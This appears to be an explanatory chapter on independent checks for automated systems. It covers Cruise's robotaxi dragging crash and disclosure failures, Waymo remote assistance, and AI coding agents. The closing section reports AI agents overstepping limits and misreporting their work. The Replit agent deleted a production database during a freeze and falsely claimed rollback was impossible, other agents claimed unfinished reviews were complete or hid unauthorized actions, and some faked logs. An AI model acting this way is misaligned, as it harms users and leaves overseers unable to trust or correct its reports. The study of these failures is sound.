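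The collision detector registered the impact but relied on the tracking data to locate it. Because that data was wrong, the detector placed the impact with her on the side of the car instead of the front, which triggered a pullover instead of an emergency stop. The detector therefore could not serve as an independent check on the tracking. The failure to recognize her as a person made no difference at this stage, because the software responded to any small object the car hit as if it might be a person.

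The software also failed to recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to end, because its map mislabeled the edge of that lane. It therefore rejected the spot and searched for another.

Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause of the dragging and the map error a contributing factor, and says that correcting either one would probably have kept the car still. The ranking still makes sense, because a correct map would have protected her only by luck and would not have helped someone trapped under a car in a middle lane.

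The car had other evidence that something was wrong. A wide-angle camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The anti-lock brakes reacted when the wheel ran over her, and the traction control reacted when her body resisted the car's motion. The clues at Three Mile Island were also spread across separate instruments, but people there could have put them together. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and not driven on without investigating.

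Koopman (2024) argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that waiting for a remote human to confirm it was safe to move would have avoided the dragging. According to his timeline, remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, so waiting a few seconds would have given someone a chance to look. That person might still have misjudged the scene, since the remote center classed the crash as a minor collision. But one of its operators later recalled seeing the woman land on the hood and hearing the bumps, which should have been enough reason to keep the car still.

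### What Cruise's staff knew by morning

Some of the people working for Cruise soon knew more about the crash than the car had detected. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took more than 100 photographs and videos. But a supervisor told the contractor to bring the phone in, apparently to protect the woman's privacy, so the pictures didn't go through the usual online channel. They reached a company database by 2:23 a.m.

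Managers were meanwhile working from a 14-second video that ended before the car pulled over. Early news reports had blamed the robotaxi without mentioning the Nissan, and the company's crisis team focused on correcting them. Its press staff prepared a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again, but the staff who drafted the statement did not yet know it had moved.

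A 45-second video showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system notified nobody until 6:28, when it had finished processing all the car's other data. At 3:45, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues that data from the remote center showed the car moving another one or two car lengths, and that he believed the woman had been underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time the company's meetings with officials began.

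The press staff still kept giving reporters the "complete stop" statement well into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at the impact. One employee wrote that leadership was leaning toward not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

### What officials saw on October 3

Cruise's team met to prepare for a briefing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Notes from the meeting described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". The team decided to play the full video and wait for questions, because they thought the video needed no explanation.

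| Audience | What Cruise showed | Did they learn of the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's transportation adviser | The full video, with connection problems | She noticed that the car moved again, according to Cruise, but did not ask about dragging |
| NHTSA | A video that kept freezing or blacking out | Not in the meeting; Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably the full video, with interruptions; the DMV says it ended at the first stop | No; another agency told the DMV later |
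| California Public Utilities Commission, by phone | Nothing; Cruise says it offered the video, which the commission's analyst denies | No |
| City transportation, police and fire officials | The full video, several times, without interruptions | Yes |

The full video had nine panes and no sound. Anyone who watched it attentively could see the car move again, and a Cruise employee who first saw it at the meeting with city officials described the moment as a "jolt of lightning". But Cruise staff recalled that some DMV officials were too shocked by the Nissan's impact to keep watching. Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, watched the regulators' faces more than the screen at the DMV meeting, and said he left still unaware of the dragging.

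Cruise later complained that NHTSA had raised no remaining concerns after its briefing. But this was poor evidence that the officials had understood what happened. Officials who missed the dragging had no reason to ask about it, whereas the city officials who clearly saw it asked several questions and had Cruise replay the video. The lack of questions should have made Cruise suspect that the regulators had missed the dragging. Some employees apparently did, and were relieved. According to one interviewee, someone who had been at the DMV meeting said afterward that "we dodged a bullet".

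NHTSA's rules required Cruise to describe in writing what happened before, during and after the crash, and a plain sentence about the dragging would have solved the problem. Cruise filed its first report about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video, but left out the dragging. For the ten-day report, a paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the incident and on the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her condition, but the paralegal told NHTSA that there were no updates. Cruise disclosed the dragging in its third report, on November 3, after pressure from General Motors.

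Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) notes that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that it interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but none of the regulators. Cruise later admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. On the written report, that admission deserves more weight than the finding of the company's own lawyers. The admission does not show that Cruise planned to hide the video, which it sent to NHTSA less than three hours after their meeting.

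### The suspension, the recall and the fines

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It cited the car's behavior toward an injured pedestrian and the company's failure to disclose the pullover. Cruise then stopped its driverless operations in every city and recalled the driving system in 950 vehicles.

Cruise sent a software update wirelessly to the test cars that had human supervisors, and had to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to service (*NHTSA Recall #23E086000*). The company said the update would have kept the car stationary on October 2, but another crash could mislead the sensors in a different way. A rule that the car must stay still until a person has checked would depend less on the software diagnosing each crash correctly.

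NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The settlement also required a plan for improving the company's crash reporting, according to CarPro's *GM's Cruise Fined $2 Million for Falsifying Crash Records*. Claims Journal (2024) reported that in November, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, also for its reporting, under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

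Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise accepted the law firm's conclusions and promised to follow all its recommendations.

### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road from between two stopped vehicles. The car had been traveling at 17 mph and braked before hitting her. It stopped in its lane almost immediately and stayed there, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators.

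A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the Waymo car to the curb, where it waited for the police. In the Cruise case in San Francisco, a bystander had called 911, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did. The Waymo car stayed stopped until a person gave it directions, whereas the Cruise car had started moving again on its own.

The Santa Monica case was much easier, however. It happened in daylight, and the girl got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries, so the agent had good evidence that nobody was under the car. The NTSB account does not establish what the agent would have seen if she had been trapped there. In San Francisco, the robotaxi had only a partial view of the legs of the woman under it.

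## Robotaxis that ask a remote human for help

The agent who directed the Waymo car to the curb in Santa Monica was giving remote assistance, which means that a distant human gives a driverless vehicle information or advice while the vehicle still does the driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these agents respond to requests the cars send and do not watch the cars continuously.

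The car's software determines when a human looks at the scene, so a remote agent is not quite an operator. This saves a great deal of labor, but the car will not request help if its software misreads a scene without detecting any uncertainty.

### What the agent sees and who decides

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff, and their replies describe broadly similar systems. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a driverless Aurora truck may ask for help at an unusual road closure, and it follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

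Waymo said in its reply that a car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, even if the software could confidently proceed. Sometimes the agent only has to check whether the car is clean, and other times the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. The software keeps working on the problem and resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

Tesla's remote staff can also drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph off a fast road, but it had never used the tool outside training.

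According to Waymo (2024), the remote agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and look at a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives. That picture is the software's own report, so it repeats any mistake the software has made. The video is therefore the better check, though a dirty lens would spoil both.

The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. This protection works when the car can detect the danger itself. It is much weaker when the car asks a factual question because its own evidence is unclear. The software then has little basis for rejecting the answer.

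### Staffing, location and delay

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half worked in two cities in the Philippines. A team based only in the United States handled collisions and dealt with the police.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that only Waymo used staff abroad. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driver's license but not an American one, though Waymo says it trains them on the road rules where its cars drive. The report also compares how long signals take to travel between cars and agents.

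| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | US and the Philippines | 150 from US centers, 250 from abroad |
| May Mobility | US | 100 to 140, or 500 at worst |
| Nuro | US | 200 |
| Motional | US | 300 from car to agent, 80 back |
| Zoox | US | 333 at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | US | Not disclosed |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous to steer a car remotely. When an agent only answers a question, the exchange takes seconds, mostly because the agent has to look at the scene and respond. Waymo's network round trip to the Philippines takes about half a second, 0.2 seconds longer than one within the United States.

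Outsiders would learn more from the number of requests, but all seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it is a poor measure of performance because the cars resolve most requests alone. That is a reason to publish both the number of requests and the number that agents answer. Without those figures, regulators cannot tell how close the agents are to their limit on an ordinary day.

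### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so state law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. It was daylight and the weather was clear. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the following preliminary sequence:

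1. An empty Waymo car heading east stops for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars pass the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car sends a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passes the bus, in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answers "No".
6. The Waymo car drives past the bus while its stop arms are still out, and the car behind does the same.

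There was no crash. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would come out in 2027 at the earliest.

The car's question combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the agent took it for some other vehicle, saw a school bus with its lights off, or could not make out the lights and guessed. An agent's uncertainty about the lights should have kept the car where it was, but the car would have received the same "No" in all three cases. Waymo could separate these cases by asking two questions and accepting "can't tell" as an answer.

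The car should need stronger evidence to leave than to stay, because a wrong "No" sends it past children who may be crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" only keeps an empty car waiting for a minute.

One answer from a remote agent may not be enough to justify driving on. Suppose the car's cameras make it 90% likely that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. Before the answer, the odds that the signals are active are 9 to 1. A "No" is 49 times as likely when they are inactive as when they are active, so the odds fall to 9 to 49. That leaves a 16% chance that the signals are active, which is too high when children may be boarding. The agent's answer is useful evidence, but software that replaces its own estimate with that answer ignores the camera evidence that made the car stop.

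In Austin, the human seems to have been a new source of error, because the car had stopped correctly and moved after it received a wrong answer. But it might have moved anyway, since Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven away from school buses the previous fall. Four drivers had already passed the bus, which may have suggested to the agent that its signals were off. The NTSB has not yet established what the agent saw or why the answer was wrong.

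Markey's office suggests that a slow connection may have given the agent outdated information. That is an unlikely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan, the car was stopped, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. A lag of a fraction of a second should have made no difference.

The bus's cameras, which record vehicles passing its stop arms, provided an independent check. Koopman attributes the large number of reports from Austin mainly to these cameras. In Atlanta, a person has to witness a violation for it to be reported. A city with neither cameras nor alert witnesses would have few violations on record, no matter how its robotaxis behaved.

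### The December recall

Waymo had recalled its software a month before the January incident for a different fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's signals were still active. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some then calculated that they were blocking the bus and, like the Cruise robotaxi, left a safe stop to deal with a less important problem.

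Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and November 17 and filed the recall on December 10. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said its recent fixes were sufficient and declined the Texas authorities' request to suspend service. The Austin school district could request a suspension but not order one. Koopman reports that the district had wanted the cars off the road only during bus hours, and points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in them.

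The January incident happened two months after the update. The update may still have worked as intended, because changing how a car makes way for a bus does not prevent the same violation when a remote agent gives the car a wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had been adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported the update complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

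This does not prove that the update had no effect, because the period after it is much longer than the period before. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before the update and 15 in the next six months of school. Then 60% of them would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate had halved. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the actual rates. But even a halved rate would be a poor result for a repair that was supposed to end the behavior.

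Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may proceed and wait for the answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked during smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

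Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities commission a timeline. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose well above their usual level and the agents fell behind. Some cars waited at intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a stoppage. Waymo says some of these had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and workers retrieved the rest. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers had to move. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings apparently went well.

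A system that works all afternoon can fail within minutes. Suppose 100 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 200 a minute. They can keep up with 190 requests a minute, apart from short waits when several arrive at once. But if a blackout raises the number to 260, the queue grows by 60 every minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
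|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 1.5 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 1,200 | 6 minutes |

The queue reaches 400 requests in less than seven minutes, after which every new request during the surge waits at least two minutes. If the surge ends after ten minutes and requests drop to 150 a minute, the agents reduce the queue by only 50 a minute and need another 12 minutes to clear it.

A real queue cannot keep growing like this, because a waiting car does not send new requests. In a fleet of 829 cars, the queue would stop growing well before it reached 1,200, but only because much of the fleet was standing still.

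In this example, the company could stop the queue from growing by having 130 agents instead of 100, or by cutting requests by a quarter, to 195 a minute. Waymo's main remedy was to reduce requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there use that information to request help with dark signals less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, which should let staff act sooner.

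This makes more sense than hiring enough agents for the worst day. A blackout leaves hundreds of cars uncertain about the same fact, so one person who knows about the power failure can resolve much of that uncertainty for all of them. But a mistaken entry would also affect every car in the region, rather than the single car affected by an agent's mistaken answer.

The cautious rule made sense for each car on its own. Standing still at a dark intersection is usually safer than driving into it while unsure, and the car had a clear condition for moving again. The rule stopped working when hundreds of cars needed the same small group of people to clear them to move. A state that is safe for one robotaxi may therefore not be safe for a fleet, especially if fire engines have to use the same streets.

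### Wuhan and stops across a whole fleet

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. So many cars are very unlikely to have failed separately. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 had an independent 1% chance of breaking down on a given day, about ten would break down on average, and the chance of 100 doing so would be negligible. The cause was probably something the cars shared, such as a software release, a central server or a mobile network.

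The number does not show which of these was the cause, and each has a different remedy. A company can limit the damage from a bad software release by installing it on a few cars first. A failed server matters less if the cars can park without it, and a second mobile network helps only if the first one was the problem. More remote agents would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they would not help cars that they cannot reach.

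Several American companies told Markey that their cars can pull over without human help if they lose their connection. This fallback is sensible for one car but harder for a hundred cars in the same district, which would all need curb space at once. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo still had contact with its fleet, so it could tell the cars to park and then bring them back to its depots in waves.

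California has since given emergency officials a limited power over whole fleets. Companies must answer their calls within 30 seconds, and officials can have a company direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This lets someone outside the company clear the way for a fire engine. But the company must be able to reach its cars, and the cars must be able to move, so this power would be least useful in a failure that froze them in place.

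### California's freeway order

On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, but Waymo could continue to operate on other streets. A regulator imposed this hold, rather than an operator.

The DMV cited two recent incidents as grounds for the ban, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

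Remote assistance offers little protection against this kind of error, because a car that does not recognize a closure will not ask about it.

Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. It also voluntarily restricted its freeway operations in other markets. It continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

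Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. But cars with a good average can still perform badly in particular situations, such as closed freeway lanes, where the people at risk are workers on foot. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

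This was the second hold of the year for the same problem. Waymo cars had driven into construction zones on May 18, and the DMV told KQED that restrictions and corrective actions followed (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). In a recall notice, NHTSA warned that the software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and brought them back gradually from late July. Just over three months later, its cars were entering closures again, so whatever evidence had supported resuming was not good enough.

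The new restriction lasts until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions". That rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, but the DMV's statement does not specify a test. A demanding test might require Waymo to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter, which would take about 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure. Waymo could collect these with specialists at the wheel, as long as it also counted the times when a specialist had to intervene. The DMV could check that count against records from road crews and the highway patrol.

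## Coding agents that misreport their own work

A code freeze is a hold, like California's freeway order. Nobody may change the software until somebody lifts the freeze. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, declared one while building an app with Replit's coding agent, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands. During the freeze, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

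The agent then claimed that Replit's rollback function could not restore databases and that every version had been destroyed, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). But the rollback worked when Lemkin used it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses, so there was already an independent way to check the agent's claim.

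When asked what had happened, the agent produced an apology and the explanation that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. News reports widely repeated this explanation, but it was another self-report and therefore weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

### A freeze in words and a freeze in permissions

Lemkin's freeze existed only as text, including, by SaaStr's count, eleven warnings in capital letters. An instruction like this becomes part of the model's input, and the model has to apply it correctly before every action. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of following a freeze on each action, the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 actions is about 63%.

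Permissions are enforced outside the model. If the agent's account can only read the database, the database rejects a delete command no matter what the model outputs. Factory engineers similarly give the emergency stop its own circuit so that it doesn't depend on the machine's control software.

Replit offered Lemkin no such barrier. Development and live data shared one database, and the agent could write to it. On July 20 Lemkin posted that there was no way to enforce a freeze. By his account, the agent broke the new freeze seconds after that post.

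Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon announced separate databases for development and production, and a mode for planning without touching the code. Today the agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot change the original directly, according to Replit's *Development and production databases*. It can still change the original indirectly, because if it removes a column from the development database, publishing the app applies that change to the production database. Replit flags changes that could delete data and waits for approval, so the last protection depends on a person understanding the warning. The restriction covers only the database, and SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

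### How often agents claim a review they did not finish

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaiming, or reporting more work or success than the record shows. They gave 12 models five long but feasible review jobs, such as auditing a billing service's code or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review. The files for each job fit within the amount of text each model can take in at once, so no agent had to skip any. Each model did each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Google's Gemini refused.

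A file counted as read if the agent's tools had returned at least one line found in no other file. Even by that generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). Another model then compared each final report with the list of files read. Of the 774 reports on incomplete reviews, 409 (53%) falsely claimed that the review was complete, 213 (28%) didn't mention the unread files, and 152 (20%) disclosed them.

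| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed complete | Gap left out | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 40 | 22 | 12 | 85% |
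| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 96% |

The results for Grok-4.6 show why omissions have to count as misreporting. The model made the fewest false claims, but its reports misled about as often as Claude Fable 5's because it usually didn't mention the gap in its work.

A claim of completeness was therefore weak evidence that a review was complete. Overall, 32% of reviews were complete. Even if all 366 complete reviews came with such a claim, only 47% of the 775 claims were true.

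The false claims also hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that read every file. Agents that said their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their users knew to look further.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring agents to delegate work to subagents raised the share of complete reviews. However, 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

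These rates don't represent all agent work, because Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against it, although Opus 5 still had the lowest misleading rate.

### Reports from real software projects

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from ordinary work, sampled from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents on public software projects. A claim was unfaithful if the agent's records contradicted it or did not support it, so some unfaithful claims may have been true by luck. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

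A separate analysis of the kinds of errors agents make covered 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after a user challenged them. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated success, 45 misreported an observation such as a count or a test result, 42 gave a faulty technical explanation, and 28 misattributed evidence, with some claims in more than one group. Overstated success may be a smaller share of all errors, because the analysis included only errors that users noticed, and software that still fails is easier to notice than a wrong explanation.

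In one case, a pull request (a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept) came from a contributor's own copy of the project.

1. The agent merges the changes, and 225 tests pass.
2. It uploads the result to a new branch in the main project and reports "Done."
3. The pull request does not change, because it tracks a branch in the contributor's copy.
4. The user sees that the pull request still shows conflicts and questions the report.
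5. The agent tries a different branch name, which has no effect, and eventually finds that it has been uploading to the wrong place.
6. It uploads the work to the contributor's copy and confirms that the pull request now contains it.

The tests and the first upload were real, but both would have looked the same whether or not the work reached the pull request. They were no evidence that it had, just as the lamp at Three Mile Island was no evidence that the valve had closed. The pull request's page showed directly whether the work had arrived, and the user happened to look at it.

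In another case, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed for the previous version. The new version had not started.

AI companies have found similar problems in their own models. Smyth and colleagues cite the system cards (published test reports) for Anthropic's Claude 5 models, which include scores for false claims that a task was complete. According to its card, Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors seen in coding work. According to *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026), OpenAI later shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how it reported back to users.

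OpenAI had already tried to train this behavior out of its models. It traced false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it began rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still misled in 94% of the reviews they did not complete. The training may have helped, but it was not enough, and it is still unknown whether any training can guarantee honesty.

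### When a false report is a knowing one

The Replit agent's claim about the rollback may have been a bad guess. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Replit has since given it that access. This is a sensible fix for missing information, but it would do little about a system that reports falsely even when it has the facts.

The agents that overstated which files they had reviewed had a record in their input of every file they had opened. This does not prove they knew their reports were false, since a model can fail to use something in its input. It is much easier to show that a report is false than to show that the agent knew it was.

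Fayyazi and colleagues tried to show the latter with paired worlds. Each task in their test comes in two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line in a policy or the status of a ticket. That fact determines whether the agent is authorized to take a critical action, such as exporting data. The task, tools and random seed are the same in both versions, so any systematic difference in the agent's behavior or internal state comes from that fact.

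They ran four open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, and looked at violations by agents that had already read the decisive fact. They also measured how reliably a probe, a simple statistical test, could detect that fact in the model's internal state when the violation occurred.

| Model | Took the unauthorized action | False reports afterward | Knowledge index from the probe |
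|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% | 0.03 |
| Muse | 3% | 71% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% | 0.81 |

Fayyazi and colleagues call the false reports knowing because the facts were available and a reminder barely helped. In one group of cases, inserting the true activity log just before the report cut the share of false reports only from 80% to 71%. That rules out missing information as the cause, but the models may still have failed to use the information they had. The probe is better evidence, and it supports the label for Muse and Qwen3.8, which also misreported most often. The probe almost never found the fact for gpt-oss, so there is much less reason to call its false reports knowing.

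In the same experiments, some agents took the forbidden action and then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted. When the request was denied, they reported that they had been unable to do the task. Agents gave false reports after 70% of violations with a late request, compared with 8% of other violations. Much of that gap reflects differences between models, because Muse made many late requests and often misreported whether or not it had made one. After accounting for these differences, false reports were 2.8 times as likely after a late request. Anyone who approves an agent's requests should therefore check the log before deciding, in case the action has already run.

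### Comparing the report with the log or the result

The most direct way to check a report is to match each claim to an entry in the log. Yang and colleagues built a tool called FaithDetector that does this using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the report and a record of everything the agent did beforehand, and must cite evidence for each judgment. They compared it with the same model when only asked to find unfaithful claims, using 2,356 claims that people had already labeled.

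| Method | Unfaithful claims it caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a simple request | 60% | 79% |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |

By these figures, about 20% of the claims were unfaithful. Among claims that FaithDetector did not flag, 3.3% were unfaithful. In the odds formula for weighing a report, the absence of an alarm has a ratio of about 7.5, which is useful but well below the 99 for a sensor that is right 99% of the time. A typical report contains about six claims, and if FaithDetector's misses were independent, such a report with no alarms would have an 18% chance of containing an unfaithful claim. The real figure is probably lower, because errors tend to occur together.

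FaithDetector raised some false alarms because it was too strict. In one case, it flagged a claim that installing software had created a certain file, because nobody had checked for the file afterward, even though the installation normally creates it.

An end-state check tests the result directly instead of relying on the agent's account. With the Replit database, this meant trying the rollback. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran a benchmark's own grading program on the saved output of five agent setups across 108 professional tasks. All five had falsely claimed to have completed tasks. When the grader could not run again, the researchers treated the claim as unconfirmed, not false. An end-state check provides stronger evidence than a log entry, but it requires a ready-made test of success, which much everyday work lacks.

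Asking another model to judge an agent's claim of success can work poorly. Sediqin and colleagues cite research in which no such judge scored above 0.65 on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. The judges gave too much weight to confident wording. FaithDetector's better results suggest that tying each claim to a particular record helps, although it was tested on a different set of reports.

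A log is an independent check only if the agent cannot write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the agents expected a grader to inspect their logs and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

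*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the simpler question of whether an agent is running at all. It proposes a server that marks an agent as unreachable when its regular signals stop. An operator or a safety program can also set a status, such as quarantined, that overrides what the agent reports. The server would expose a crashed agent, but not one that is running normally and wrongly reports "Done".

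### A verifier that sees only fresh evidence

A second program can inspect the result of an agent's work without seeing the agent's account of it. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TaskVM, a system that does this for agents that operate ordinary apps through the screen. If a user wants to postpone a briefing by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight booking must not. TaskVM stores one list of items that must change and another of items that must stay the same. When the agent reports that it has finished, a separate verifier takes fresh screenshots and closes the task only if everything on the first list has changed and nothing on the second has.

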